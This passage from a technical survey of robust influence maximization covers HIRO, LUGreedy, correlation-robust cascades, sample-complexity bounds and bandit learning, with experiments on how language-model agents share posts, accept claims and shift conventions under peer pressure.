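HIRO's guarantee applies to this kind of average. Under every θ in the range, the expected spread of the randomly chosen set is, with high probability, at least 1 − 1/e times the best worst-case spread of any single set, minus a small error. But an analyst who runs one campaign gets one set, which may do badly. The guarantee also does not hold against an opponent who sees the chosen set before setting the conditions. Kalimeris and colleagues offer a version that avoids the random choice by activating all T sets together, but this multiplies the number of starting nodes by a factor that grows with log n.

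They also prove that some structure like the shared parameters is necessary. For an arbitrary list of models, worst-case spread is as hard to approximate as the robust ratio, even if the algorithm may select (1 − δ) ln N times as many nodes. The proof adapts He and Kempe's.

The theory requires far more sampled models than is practical. The number grows in proportion to (nmBd/ε)^d, where d is the number of parameters, each parameter lies between −B and B, and ε is now the tolerated error in the spread. For 500 nodes, 2,000 edges, five parameters between −1 and 1 and an error of 50 nodes, this is about 10²⁵ models. Kalimeris and colleagues used 20 models and ten rounds in their experiments on four kinds of artificial network with 500 nodes. They report that larger samples brought little improvement, but their benchmark for this comparison was only 50 sampled models.

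HIRO performed at or near the top on all four kinds of network, and its lead over the other methods, including LUGreedy, grew with the number of trigger nodes. The experimental settings may explain part of its lead over LUGreedy. With random features and a logistic formula, edge probabilities average about 0.5. In the random network with about three links per node, an active node then activates about 1.5 others early in a cascade, which puts the network above the percolation threshold. If LUGreedy received each edge's interval over the full range of θ, the lower ends of those intervals would average about 0.09, far below the threshold. LUGreedy would then choose nodes suited to small local cascades when the true cascades are large, which was the most damaging mistake in Erkol and colleagues' experiments.

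Saha and colleagues extend HIRO to networks that gain and lose nodes and edges. Their algorithm, RIME, estimates spread by picking a node, following randomly drawn live edges in reverse, and recording which nodes could have activated it. A trigger set whose nodes appear in many of these records has a large spread. RIME keeps separate records for each sampled value of θ. When a new edge appears, it extends only the records that the edge affects and updates the chosen sets. It starts over only after large changes, such as a doubling of the network.

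Saha and colleagues report that RIME was several orders of magnitude faster than recomputing everything after each change and produced sets of comparable quality. RIME assumes that the analyst sees each change to the network and knows the features of the nodes involved. It therefore helps with links that change, but not with links nobody has recorded.

### Unknown dependence between edges

The correlation-robust model of Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues allows a vast number of joint distributions for the edges, but the resulting problem is easier than the ones above.

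If each edge's length is its probability of failing, 1 − p, then a node's worst-case probability of activation is 1 minus its shortest distance from the trigger set, or 0 if that distance exceeds 1. Lengths add along a path because, in the worst case, no two of its edges fail together. Failures on alternative paths overlap as much as possible, so a second route to the same node adds nothing. For a node at the end of a single path of ten edges with p = 0.9, the worst-case probability is 0, compared with 0.35 if the edges fail independently.

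A program can compute these distances exactly, without simulating any cascades. The worst-case spread is also submodular, unlike the minimum over an arbitrary list of models. Each node takes its activation probability from the nearest trigger node, so a new trigger node raises the probability only for nodes that are closer to it than to any existing trigger node. There are fewer such nodes as the set grows. Greedy selection of exactly k nodes therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible worst-case spread, with no sampling error.

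In theory, assuming independence can lead to very poor results. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues give an example by Will Ma in which a root has several branches. In a version with four branches, each branch begins with two consecutive edges of probability 0.5. The second edge leads to a gateway node that activates 100 more nodes with certainty.

| Single trigger node | Spread if edges are independent | Spread under the worst dependence |
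|---|---|---|
| Root | 104 | 3 |
| One gateway node | 101 | 101 |

An analyst who assumes independence picks the root and gains 3%. Under the worst dependence, a branch's two uncertain edges are never live at once, and choosing the root loses 97% of the attainable spread.

The choice mattered much less on real networks. The researchers selected 40 nodes in a network of 7,115 Wikipedia users and 40 in one of 1,490 political blogs, assigning edge probabilities in three ways. Sets chosen under independence achieved 91% to 98% of the worst-case spread of the robust sets. When the edges were independent, the robust sets achieved 93% to 99% of the spread of the sets chosen under independence. The robust sets were also faster to compute, taking under 100 seconds on the Wikipedia network in one comparison where the independent model took at least 400. An analyst could reasonably choose the robust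 method for its speed alone, provided the edge probabilities are accurate.

### Exact methods and another propagation rule

An exact algorithm would avoid the 37% that greedy selection may lose. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues write the correlation-robust problem as a mixed-integer linear program, in which each node has a variable equal to 1 if it is in the trigger set and 0 if not. A standard solver could find the best set, but it was too slow on both of their networks, so they used the greedy algorithm. They also cite *An Exact Algorithm for Robust Influence Maximization* (Nannicini, Sartor and colleagues, 2019), which deals with the linear threshold model when its parameters are uncertain. Even an exact algorithm will return a set with a low robust ratio if every set has one, as in the two-clique example.

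Exact solutions are much easier to find under the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people repeatedly average their own fixed inner opinion with the opinions their contacts express. *Robust Opinion Maximization* uses this model with uncertain inner opinions. The planner adjusts how stubbornly each person holds to their inner opinion, rather than choosing a trigger set. This stubbornness determines the person's share of influence on the final average.

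Suppose three people have inner opinions of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and an error could reduce any one of them to 0. If the first person has all the influence, the average opinion is 0.9 without the error and 0 in the worst case. The best plan gives each person influence in inverse proportion to their opinion, so that all three contribute equally, and it guarantees an average of about 0.53. The average opinion is a sum of influence shares multiplied by inner opinions, and this simple structure, which cascades lack, lets an algorithm find the exact optimum in a time that grows only slightly faster than the number of people.

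### What the guarantees assume

All the guarantees for cascades require the true model to lie inside the uncertainty set. Confidence intervals allow for random error, but not for bias in the estimation method. On Flixster, the user with a single recorded film had estimated probabilities of 1 on twenty edges. Intervals of 20% around those estimates would run from 0.8 to 1 and might well exclude the true values.

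Unrecorded links also fall outside the set unless the analyst adds them. If the analyst gave every unrecorded pair of nodes an interval from 0 to 2/n, the lowest probabilities would not change, but at the highest probabilities the added edges alone would join a large share of the network into one component. LUGreedy's bound would then be close to 0 on any large network where cascades are small at the lowest probabilities.

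LUGreedy also needs spread to rise with every edge probability, since otherwise σ⁻(S) is not the lowest spread that S can have. Power grids may violate this condition, because a failure can reduce the load on a neighbouring substation.

The greedy steps in LUGreedy, Saturate Greedy and HIRO rely on spread being submodular under every model. Complex contagions can violate this condition, so adding one to the list of models can make a seed set look more robust than it is. For example, an analyst might run Saturate Greedy on the hubs-and-strip example with two models, independent cascades with p = 0.2 and the rule that a node needs two active contacts. The algorithm compares a set's spread under each model with a reference spread for that model. Under the two-contact rule, a greedy search for the reference that breaks ties by number of edges picks the two hubs, with a spread of 2. Against that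 reference, the hubs have a ratio of 1 under both models, and the algorithm reports a perfect result. Their true robust ratio is 2/30, or 0.07, while strip nodes 1 and 2 have a robust ratio of 0.48.

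## Measuring the dynamics to narrow the uncertainty

An analyst can narrow the interval for an edge's probability by observing more transmission attempts along that edge. The width falls with the square root of the number of attempts, so halving an interval takes four times as much data. On a large network, the analyst therefore needs to decide how narrow the intervals must be and which edges to observe more.

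### A number of samples that is always enough

Wei Chen and colleagues prove that a certain number of samples per edge is enough on any network. A sample is one attempt: activate the node at the start of the edge and record whether the node at its end activates. With n nodes, m edges and k trigger nodes, the analyst samples every edge

t = 2m²n² ln(2m/γ) / (k²ε²)

times and runs LUGreedy on the resulting intervals. With probability at least 1 − γ, the intervals contain all the true probabilities, and the chosen set has a robust ratio of at least (1 − 1/e)(1 − ε).

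Take a network with n = 100, m = 500 and k = 5, and let ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.05. Then m²n² is 2.5 × 10⁹ and ln(2m/γ) is 9.9, so

t = 2 × 2.5 × 10⁹ × 9.9 / 0.25 ≈ 2 × 10¹¹.

The 500 edges together need about 10¹⁴ samples, which give intervals 0.00001 wide. The proof shows where this number comes from.

1. As in the argument for HIRO, changing all m probabilities by up to w changes the spread of any set by at most mnw.
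2. A set of k nodes always has a spread of at least k. If mnw is at most kε, the set's lowest spread is at least 1 − ε times its highest.
3. A standard inequality for averages of coin flips gives the number of samples that makes every interval this narrow.

Steps 1 and 2 assume opposite extremes. Step 1 allows one edge to affect nearly n nodes, but this can happen only if cascades are large, and then the spread is far above k. Wei Chen and colleagues show that step 1 is nearly tight on a network of two rings. The edges within each ring always transmit, and the m − n edges joining the rings have probabilities between 0 and w. With 100 nodes, 500 edges and one trigger node, the cascade always fills a ring of 50 nodes. If all 400 joining edges lead to the other ring, they add at most about 50 × 400w nodes on average. To keep the lowest spread within 10% of the highest, w must be about 0.00025.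 The formula gives 0.000002, which requires almost 16,000 times as many samples.

A second version of the bound limits the relative error on each edge. If no probability is below 0.01, it requires about 10¹⁰ samples per edge in the 100-node example. This figure allows for errors compounding over a path of up to 100 edges. If cascades never last more than five steps, the requirement falls by a factor of about 400.

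Both versions also require an accurate spread for every possible set, although the analyst only has to choose one. Suppose every edge in the star-and-tree example has an estimated probability of 0.3. The root is certain to be the best node if its spread with all probabilities at their lowest exceeds the hub's with all at their highest. This is true when the intervals extend less than 0.057 either side of the estimates, which takes about 1,200 samples per edge. The first formula gives 1.5 × 10¹⁰. If the true probability were close to 0.125, where the two nodes are equally good, identifying the better one would take far more samples, but choosing the wrong one would barely reduce the spread.

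### Sampling along cascades

Uniform sampling tests an edge in a remote part of the network as heavily as one that every large cascade crosses. Wei Chen and colleagues propose a method that concentrates on the edges that large cascades cross.

1. Compute an interval for each edge from the samples so far.
2. Run LUGreedy to get a candidate set and its value of α.
3. Start a batch of cascades from the candidate set. Whenever a node activates, record the outcome on each of its outgoing edges.
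4. Update the intervals and choose a new candidate. Stop when α exceeds a target.

The experiments used 50 trigger nodes, batches of 5,000 cascades and a target α of 0.8. Reaching that target guarantees a robust ratio of about 0.51. With the original 318 samples per edge, α was only about 0.04 on the one-topic Flixster network and 0.08 on the mixed one.

The interval formula accounts for part of this poor start. On the one-topic network, an edge that failed in all 318 attempts still gets an upper limit of about 0.15. An exact binomial calculation with the same joint confidence over all 23,252 edges would put the limit near 0.05. A tighter formula would probably have raised α without any new data.

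On the one-topic network, the three sampling schemes gave these results.

| Edges sampled | Average samples per edge | α reached |
|---|---|---|
| All edges equally | 77,318 | 0.8 |
| Edges leaving any node that a cascade activates | 33,033 | 0.8 |
| Edges leaving the candidate set only | no number was enough | 0.118 |

Cascade-based sampling needed less than half as much data as uniform sampling. Both needed far less than the general bound, which is about 4 × 10¹⁶ samples per edge for this network and target. The methods ranked in the same order on the mixed Flixster network and on NetHEPT, the physics co-authorship network.

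Even the better method used about 100 times the original data, and all the samples were simulated coin flips with known probabilities. A firm cannot repeat a campaign thousands of times under the same conditions. A researcher who can query language-model agents directly can collect repeated samples more easily, since each query can serve as a fresh attempt.

### Edges that stay unobserved

The third scheme failed because its candidate set soon stopped changing. The analyst kept refining estimates for the same few edges, while the wide intervals on other edges kept α low. Following whole cascades reduces this problem but cannot remove it if the candidate's cascades never reach the edges that a better set depends on.

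In the star-and-tree example, suppose every interval runs from 0.05 to 0.3, and the true probability is 0.1 in the star and 0.3 in the tree. LUGreedy picks the hub, so every cascade starts there and samples only the star's ten edges. The estimate of the hub's spread settles at 2.0, but the root's spread could still be anything from 1.35 to 6.1. Because LUGreedy compares candidates at the lowest probabilities, it keeps the hub, and α stays at 2.0/6.1, or 0.33. The low α correctly indicates that a much better set may exist, but the method never collects the data needed to find it. Starting some cascades from the greedy set for the highest probabilities, here the root, would solve the problem.

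Researchers on multi-armed bandits study this conflict between using the best-looking option and trying others. In influence maximization, the learner chooses a trigger set in each of many rounds, watches the cascade and updates the edge estimates. The aim is to minimise the spread lost over all rounds together. Vaswani, Lakshmanan and Schmidt (2015), in *Influence Maximization with Bandits*, compared four strategies:

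- always choose the best set under the current estimates;
- do the same, but choose a random set in a small and falling share of rounds;
- draw each probability at random from its current distribution and choose the best set for the draws;
- add a bonus to each estimate, larger for edges with fewer attempts, and choose the best set for the raised values.

Vaswani and colleagues simulated 1,000 rounds with 50 trigger nodes on four networks. On NetHEPT, the first strategy ended with the lowest average loss, and the bonus strategy improved very slowly. The bonus for an edge with T attempts after t rounds is √(3 ln t / 2T). After 1,000 rounds, an edge with 100 attempts still has a bonus of 0.32, far more than most influence probabilities. They capped the raised estimates at 0.2, so even after 1,000 rounds, every edge with fewer than about 260 attempts had the same estimate of 0.2.

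The results were different on a Flickr network with 105,000 nodes and 2.3 million edges. The first and third strategies settled on a set early and stopped learning about other edges. The second found a much better set, although its schedule included only about 31 random rounds in 1,000. A little exploration can therefore help a lot on a large network, where the first good set found is less likely to be near the best.

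### Choosing from existing records

An engineer cannot repeatedly black out substations to learn how failures spread, so has to work from past events. For this case, *Offline Learning for Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses the lowest plausible probability for every edge and then runs an ordinary search. This procedure is the first step of LUGreedy.

Liu and colleagues show that the records that matter are those covering the edges a cascade from the best set would try. Their bound depends on C, the largest ratio, across all edges, of the chance that a cascade from the best set would try an edge to the chance that a recorded cascade tries it. With N recorded cascades, the loss from imperfect data is at most proportional to √(C/N), up to a logarithmic factor, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate in general.

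Edges that the best set's cascades never reach have a ratio of zero, so the records can omit them. Under the pessimistic estimates, a lack of data only makes a rival set look worse. The search fails when the best set's edges have few records, because that set then looks worse than it is.

Suppose the root is the best node in the star-and-tree example, with p = 0.3. If each recorded cascade starts from one of the 57 nodes at random, only one in 57 tries the edges leaving the root, and C is 57. If half the cascades start at the root, C is 2, and the same accuracy takes about 1/28 as many records. If all of them start at the hub, C is infinite and there is no guarantee. The analyst does not know the best set in advance, so C cannot be used to check real data, but its dependence on where cascades start is a reason to collect records from several plausible sets.

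### When only activations are visible

All these methods work best when the analyst sees whether each attempt along an edge succeeded, which papers on bandits call edge-level feedback. A shop usually has only what they call node-level feedback: it knows who bought a product and when, but not whose recommendation persuaded them.

Suppose a node has two contacts that always become active in the same step, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 of activating it. The node then activates in 55% of cases. From these data we can infer only that (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 0.45, which would also hold if the two probabilities were swapped or if both were about 0.33. Estimating each probability separately requires cascades in which one contact is active without the other.

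Vaswani and colleagues tried two remedies. One finds the probabilities that make the observed activations most likely, and the other credits one active contact chosen at random. On NetHEPT, a node had only 1.175 newly active contacts on average, so ambiguity was rare, and both remedies lost only slightly more spread than edge-level feedback did. The estimated probabilities can still be badly wrong. By their formula, if random credit mislabels an edge in 1% of cases, an edge with an estimated probability of 0.01 has a relative error of 98%. As with errors in assumed probabilities, the forecast of spread can be unreliable even when the set is well chosen.

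Guarantees are also harder to obtain with node-level feedback. With edge-level feedback, an optimistic learner can set every probability to the top of its own interval and run a greedy search. Node-level data constrain the probabilities jointly. In the example, either contact could have a probability of 0.55, but not both, so the learner must search for the best set and the most favourable probabilities consistent with the data at the same time.

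Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Online Influence Maximization under the Independent Cascade Model with Node-Level Feedback*, prove that if a learner can solve this joint problem, its average loss per round, relative to the approximation the solver can achieve, falls towards zero. They concede that such a solver is hard to build. The published version claimed that an ordinary search was enough, but a later correction withdrew the claim because of "severe bugs". Their method begins by activating each node alone many times. For a network of 100 nodes in which some node has ten incoming edges, this phase lasts more than 50 million rounds.

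Trials with a single starting node also cannot detect reinforcement. If nodes in the hubs-and-strip example need two active contacts, no single node ever activates another, so every estimated edge probability is 0. An analyst would conclude that nothing spreads, even though strip nodes 1 and 2 together reach all 30 nodes of the strip. Narrow intervals around those zeros would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong model.

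### Accurate predictions without a good choice

An analyst could learn the spread directly from pairs of trigger sets and cascade sizes, without estimating the edges. Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015), in *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples*, prove that this approach can fail to find a good trigger set even when its predictions of spread are very accurate.

Their result concerns coverage functions, in which each node covers a fixed group of people and a set's value is the number, or total weight, of people covered by at least one member. An independent cascade whose probabilities are all 0 or 1 gives a coverage function. From a reasonable number of samples, an algorithm can learn to predict the value of most new sets drawn from the same source almost exactly. An algorithm that can query the value of any set can find one worth at least 63% of the best. But no algorithm given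 only sampled sets and their values can guarantee any constant share of the best value, whatever distribution the samples come from.

A simplified version shows why. There are ten groups of 100 nodes, and the task is to choose 100 nodes. In the good group, each member covers ten people whom no other member covers. In each of the other nine groups, all the members cover the same ten people. Additional masking nodes cover everyone when enough of them act together, but 100 of them cover few people.

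Suppose every recorded set is either small or large. A small set contains at most one node from each group, and each node covers ten people whichever group it comes from. A large set contains enough masking nodes to cover everyone. An analyst can predict the size of all such cascades perfectly but cannot tell which group is good. Choosing the whole good group would cover 1,000 people, but an analyst who doesn't know which group that is can expect to cover about 190, for instance by taking ten nodes from every group.

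With enough random samples, some small sets would contain two nodes from the same group and reveal the answer. The actual proof prevents this by making good and bad groups look identical until a sample contains many more members of one group.

The theorem covers the hardest functions in the class, and real networks may be much easier. Balkanski and colleagues also show that if a node always adds at least a fraction 1 − c of its solo value, whatever set it joins, an algorithm can get close to (1 − c)² of the best value from suitable samples. With c = 0.2, that is 64%. The danger is greatest where nodes reach many of the same people, because the samples may then contain few of the combinations that matter.

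Recording which people became active, as well as how many, can remove the obstacle. In the simplified example, cascades started by two different members of a bad group reach the same ten people, while those started by different members of the good group reach different people. *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions* (2020) shows that such records can make it possible to find a trigger set that achieves a constant fraction of the best value, though not for every distribution of samples.

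### Learning from recorded cascades

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Network Inference and Influence Maximization from Samples*, extend this approach to independent cascades on unknown networks. They assume that the records show which nodes activate at each step, and that each node starts a cascade independently of the others. An edge's probability then has a simple formula. Let q be the share of cascades in which u is a starting node, a the share in which v is active after one step, and b the same share among cascades that u does not start. Then

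p(u,v) = (a − b) / (q(1 − b)).

If q = 0.2, a = 0.28 and b = 0.2, the probability is 0.08/0.16 = 0.5. An analyst can also find unrecorded links by applying the formula to every pair of nodes.

The amounts of data proven to be sufficient are again enormous. For 100 nodes that each start between 10% and 90% of cascades and stay inactive after the first step at least half the time, estimating every probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes at most about 10⁹ cascades. Choosing five nodes from the estimates, while losing at most 10% of the best spread to estimation error, takes up to 1.7 × 10²⁰ cascades, because the proof requires every probability to be accurate to within 0.00000025.

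But choosing a good trigger set may not require learning the edges. Suppose every node links to every other with probability 1, except that one link may be missing. If each node starts a cascade with probability 1/2, no practical number of records will show whether the link exists, yet any single node reaches the whole network either way. Zhang and colleagues use this idea in a second algorithm, which ignores the edges into nodes that random starting sets almost always activate. It guarantees a constant share of the best spread on any network, provided the starting sets are not much larger than k on average. Independent starts are a strong assumption for real records, since friends often take up the same thing at the same time without influencing each other.

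Spaeh and colleagues (June 2026) avoid estimating edges by choosing a set directly from a collection of observed cascades. Each cascade is a graph of the links along which activation could pass on that occasion, and a set's estimated spread is the average number of nodes it can reach across these graphs. Their algorithm adds many nodes at a time and achieves nearly 63% of the best average reach in the records. Its running time grows almost in proportion to the total number of recorded edges, whereas earlier methods with a guarantee took about n times as long.

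They also prove that, for independent cascades of at most τ steps, a constant times τk ln(n/δ)/ε² complete live-edge graphs are enough, where δ is the allowed chance of failure. Earlier bounds had n in place of τ. For 100 nodes, five trigger nodes, five steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 19,000 times the constant. Each graph contains one coin flip for every edge, so this number can be compared directly with the 2 × 10¹¹ samples per edge from uniform sampling. It is smaller mainly because the method averages the spread of whole sets, in which errors on separate edges largely cancel, instead of adding up the worst error on every edge.

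Real records rarely contain complete graphs, because if a node did not activate, nobody saw which of its links would have worked. A log of cascades that all started at the hub would show no edges in the tree, and the root's estimated spread would be 1 at most. Spaeh and colleagues tested their method on 100 simulated graphs for each of several social networks, keeping each link with a probability of 1 divided by the number of links at its starting node. The method was fast, handling a network of 1.6 million people in minutes, but the tests do not show how well it works on partial records.

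For other propagation rules, Spaeh and colleagues assume that the expected spread is submodular and that the algorithm can draw unbiased estimates of it for any set it chooses. An analyst with a simulator has this access, but one with only a fixed log does not, so the result does not contradict the impossibility theorem of Balkanski and colleagues.

Counting reachable nodes also assumes that one active contact is enough to activate a node. Suppose the log records a cascade from strip nodes 1 and 2 under the two-contact rule, with an edge to each node from every contact that helped activate it. Node 1 has a recorded path to every later node in the strip, so the method would estimate its spread on its own as 29 nodes, when its true spread is 1.

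## Measured transmission among language-model agents

Researchers can query language-model agents as often as they need, so they can measure transmission directly instead of inferring it from past cascades. The measurements so far come mostly from small or older models in simplified settings, but they conflict with several assumptions behind the search for trigger sets.

### How one agent responds

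Baumann and Starnini measured how agents run by the open-weight model mistral:7b decide whether to share a post. The prompt described a social media user who tries to maximise engagement, showed the post, and stated that m of the k accounts the user follows supported it. The agent answered yes or no, and the response function f(m,k) is the probability of a yes. The researchers estimated this function from 200 queries for each combination of m and k, with 147 values of k up to 155, or about two million queries per post. Two of the four posts were on restricting migration, one was on defunding the police and one was on the right to own a gun.

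The measured response fits neither the independent cascade model with equal edge probabilities nor a fixed-fraction rule. Under the first, f would have the same value p for every m above 0. Under the second, f would depend only on m/k. An agent that sees 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shares it with probability at most 0.01, while an agent that sees 20 of its 100 contacts share it has a probability of 0.20 to 0.94, depending on the post. The point at which the agent is as likely to share as not also changes with k.

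| Contacts | Share of contacts needed | Number of contacts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | about 6 to 7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | about 9 to 15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | about 12 to 18 |

A well-connected agent needs a larger number of its contacts to share before it activates than a poorly connected agent does, but a smaller fraction of them. An analyst who gives all agents the same threshold, whether as a number or a fraction, will therefore misjudge which agents activate easily.

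The posts differ most when an agent has few contacts. With one of three contacts sharing, an agent shares the gun post with probability 0.82 and each of the others with probability at most 0.23. This difference could change the best trigger set. Suppose every follower has three contacts, and two trigger agents have either three separate followers each or the same three followers. For the gun post, the pair with separate followers persuades 6 × 0.82 = 4.9 of them on average in the first step, while the pair with shared followers can persuade at most 3. For a post with probability 0.23, the pair with separate followers persuades only 1.4 on average, and sharing followers is better if an agent with two of three contacts sharing shares the post with probability above 0.46. This comparison is inferred from the measured probabilities. Baumann and Starnini did not test it, since they started all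 their cascades from randomly chosen agents.

### From single answers to whole cascades

Baumann and Starnini tested whether the response function predicts collective behaviour by simulating 1,000 agents on random networks with an average of two or five contacts, and on preferential-attachment networks with an average of about six. A randomly chosen fraction ρ₀ of agents shared the post at the start. In each round, the program queried the model for every agent whose number of sharing contacts had risen. Agents had no memory of earlier answers and never withdrew a post they had shared.

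An agent that ends with m sharing contacts has had m chances to share. Its total probability of having done so is

F(m,k) = 1 − (1 − f(1,k)) × (1 − f(2,k)) × ... × (1 − f(m,k)).

If f always equals p, this probability is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, as in the independent cascade model. One way to predict a cascade is to rerun the simulation with a random draw from f in place of each query. Another is to calculate the cascade's average size from the number of contacts each agent has in the network. Let q be the probability that a link leads to an active agent.

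1. Start with q = 0.
2. Take an agent with k contacts, reached along one link. Each of its other k − 1 contacts is active with probability q. Average F over the possible numbers of active contacts.
3. Average the result over all agents, weighting each by its number of contacts, because a random link is more likely to lead to a well-connected agent. Call this average A, and set the new q to ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀)A.
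4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until q stops changing. Then repeat the averaging with all k contacts and equal weight for each agent to get the final active share.

For small ρ₀, q may settle at a low value. There can be a tipping point at which a slightly larger ρ₀ removes that resting point, so q continues to a much higher one.

Both methods closely matched the full simulations, except that the police post, and to a lesser extent one migration post, spread slightly earlier than predicted. The close match is unsurprising because each answer depended only on the post, m and k, so a draw from an accurate f is equivalent to a query. Agents that remember earlier exchanges or read their contacts' arguments would need a response function with more variables.

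The starting fraction needed for a global cascade, one that reaches at least half the agents, varied between posts by a factor of 2.6 on the preferential-attachment networks (5.6% to 14.7%) and 3.5 on the random networks with five contacts on average (5.9% to 20.6%). In the target-spread problem, an analyst who measured the wrong post could therefore conclude that 59 random starters were enough when 206 were needed, even with the right model and network.

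On the sparsest networks, only the gun post produced a sudden global cascade, reaching about 73% of agents from a starting fraction of about 1.6%. The other posts spread gradually as the starting fraction rose. One persuasive contact matters so much here because a cascade grows early on only if each newly sharing agent persuades more than one other on average. If every agent had three contacts, that number would be roughly 2 × 0.82 = 1.6 for the gun post and below 0.5 for any other post.

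The 63% guarantee for greedy selection holds under Mossel and Roch's condition that each further active contact adds no more to F than the one before. For the migration and police posts, an agent with three contacts violates this condition, because its first sharing contact adds at most 0.23 while the other two together bring F close to 1. For the gun post, the first contact adds 0.82 and leaves at most 0.18 for the others, so such an agent has diminishing returns. Whether the guarantee applies may therefore depend on the text of the post. Greedy selection, which the experiments did not test, could still do well without the guarantee.

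The response f is not always monotone, since for agents with many contacts it sometimes falls slightly as more of those contacts share the post. In the simulations, adding trigger agents still does not reduce expected spread, because every new sharing contact gives the agent another chance to share and no agent withdraws a post. But if an agent saw the post only once, after many contacts had shared it, an additional trigger agent could lower its probability of sharing, so a larger trigger set might spread the post less.

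### Responses that ignore the number of contacts

Assuming that every agent responds the same way to a given fraction of sharing contacts would require fewer measurements. Baumann and Starnini tested this assumption by averaging the measured curves over all the values of k in each network, counting each value once. On the preferential-attachment networks, agents with ten or more contacts make up only 11% of the population but 94% of the values of k, so they dominate the average. These agents respond to low fractions, so the averaged curve makes the typical agent, with three to five contacts, look much too easy to persuade, and it predicts global cascades from almost no starters. Averaged over starting fractions, the error in the final active share was 17 to 38 percentage points.

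The averaged curve can also lead to underestimates. On the sparsest networks, it gives an agent with one sharing contact out of three a 0.45 probability of sharing the gun post, instead of 0.82. The forecast then misses the global cascade and is up to about 50 percentage points too low.

Measuring the response in one large group and applying it everywhere is usually worse. An agent with 152 contacts needs 12 to 18 of them to be sharing, or 8% to 12%. If an analyst applies that percentage to an agent with four contacts, one sharing contact is more than enough. If the analyst applies the count instead, the agent can never have enough. In the tests, applying the percentage predicted global cascades from the smallest starting fraction on every network, while applying the count predicted almost no spread.

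A correction based on the network's structure alone would not remove the averaging error. The error is zero when all agents have the same number of contacts and grows as those numbers become more unequal, but it also depends on which combinations of m and k the cascade passes through. On the same network, posts whose responses departed from a pure fraction rule by similar amounts had errors that differed by a factor of about two.

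These comparisons test forecasts of spread from randomly chosen starting agents. If the averaged response has different errors for hubs than for peripheral agents, it may also change which trigger set looks best, just as separate errors in the star and the tree changed the best node. No one has yet measured how much spread would be lost by choosing the wrong set for this reason.

### Claims, sources and persistence

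In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) studied whether agents accept a claim they cannot check, such as a forecast of tomorrow's temperature in Boston. The prompt stated how many of ten peers had accepted it. In two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, the probability of acceptance followed an S-shaped curve, staying low for the first few peers, rising steeply and then levelling off.

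The threshold is the number of peers at which an agent is as likely as not to accept a claim. It depended on the claim, the source and the agent's instructions. For Mistral, it was 2.1 peers for a forecast of 22°C, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C. For Qwen, the threshold for a plausible claim was 3 peers when they were described as experts and 9.4 when they were described as unreliable. Agents instructed to be sceptical never became likely to accept a claim, even with all ten peers in favour, while agents instructed to be credulous accepted it with one peer in favour.

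A search that treats thresholds as fixed properties of nodes therefore combines three things that can change separately. An operator might block a cascade by making a few agents sceptical, without removing any links, and a trigger set chosen for one claim might fail with another. However, in a table of 27 thresholds for Qwen, one underlying dimension accounted for 98% of the variation. If this holds more widely, a shared parameter, as in the uncertainty sets of Kalimeris and colleagues, would describe the uncertainty better than a separate interval for every agent.

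Banerjee and Moghaddas also simulated networks of 30 agents with six contacts each on average, using a claim of 36°C and about four random starters. The belief reached 67% of agents on clustered networks and 43% on random ones. With Mistral, the figures were 83% and 65%. These results agree with the theory of reinforced spreading, but the simulations did not test whether clustered starters spread the belief to more agents than dispersed ones.

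Two features of these simulations limit what they can predict. First, the program converted each agent's fraction of believing neighbours into a number out of ten, so agents with 1 of 2 and 50 of 100 believing neighbours responded identically. Baumann and Starnini's results show that treating such agents alike can be badly wrong. Second, the program gave undecided agents a new chance to accept at every step, even if nothing had changed. An agent with a 10% chance per step would accept within 15 steps with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁵ = 0.79. Under Baumann and Starnini's rule, it would get only one chance until another contact shared. An analyst therefore needs to know how often agents reconsider, as well as how they respond.

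In a further experiment, agents could abandon the belief. The program raised the share of permanent believers from 0 to 40% and then lowered it again. Once the whole group believed a claim, it kept believing it after the permanent believers were removed. The gap between establishing and losing the belief was widest for implausible claims. The standard assumption that active nodes stay active was therefore a good approximation after the group reached consensus. Protecting the likely trigger agents may prevent a false consensus but not reverse one. However, the experiment only withdrew support for the claim and did not introduce agents that argued against it.

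### Committed agents at hubs

Experiments on conventions include active opposition. Agents remember their recent interactions and try, in pairs, to choose the same word. Committed agents always use a rival word, and the critical fraction is the smallest share of all agents that must be committed to overturn the established word.

*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) calculated critical fractions for large groups in which every agent can interact with every other. For one pair of words and a model from DeepSeek, a committed group of 3% of agents was enough to change the convention in one direction, but changing it back took more than 63%. Establishing a third word first sometimes reduced the total number of committed agents needed, though this was true of fewer than 10% of routes through one intermediate word. Cascade models with only active and inactive states cannot represent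 such a route, and a trigger set fixed at the start cannot follow it.

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, come closest to testing chosen trigger agents. They simulated 10,000 agents using response tables that earlier work had extracted from four language models, and tested eleven word pairs in both directions. They used two networks, one with large hubs and one in which agents had nearly equal numbers of links. They placed the committed agents at hubs, at random or at the nodes with the fewest links. The last column of the table gives the committed agents' share of all link ends, calculated from the networks' degree distributions, where an agent with k links has k link ends.

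| Network | Placement | Median critical fraction | Approximate share of link ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large hubs | Hubs | 2.6% | 16% |
| Large hubs | Random | 16.0% | 16% |
| Large hubs | Fewest links | 34.9% | 17% |
| Nearly homogeneous | Hubs | 6.4% | 13% |
| Nearly homogeneous | Random | 12.8% | 13% |
| Nearly homogeneous | Fewest links | 15.4% | 13% |

Placing committed agents at hubs required the fewest of them, or tied for the fewest, in every condition. But the three placements required almost the same number of link ends. Under the simulations' main rule, the program picks a random link and its two agents interact, so an agent's number of interactions is proportional to its number of links. The hubs' advantage may therefore come almost entirely from interacting more often. The medians combine different models and word pairs, so the similarity in link ends may not hold for each model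 and word pair.

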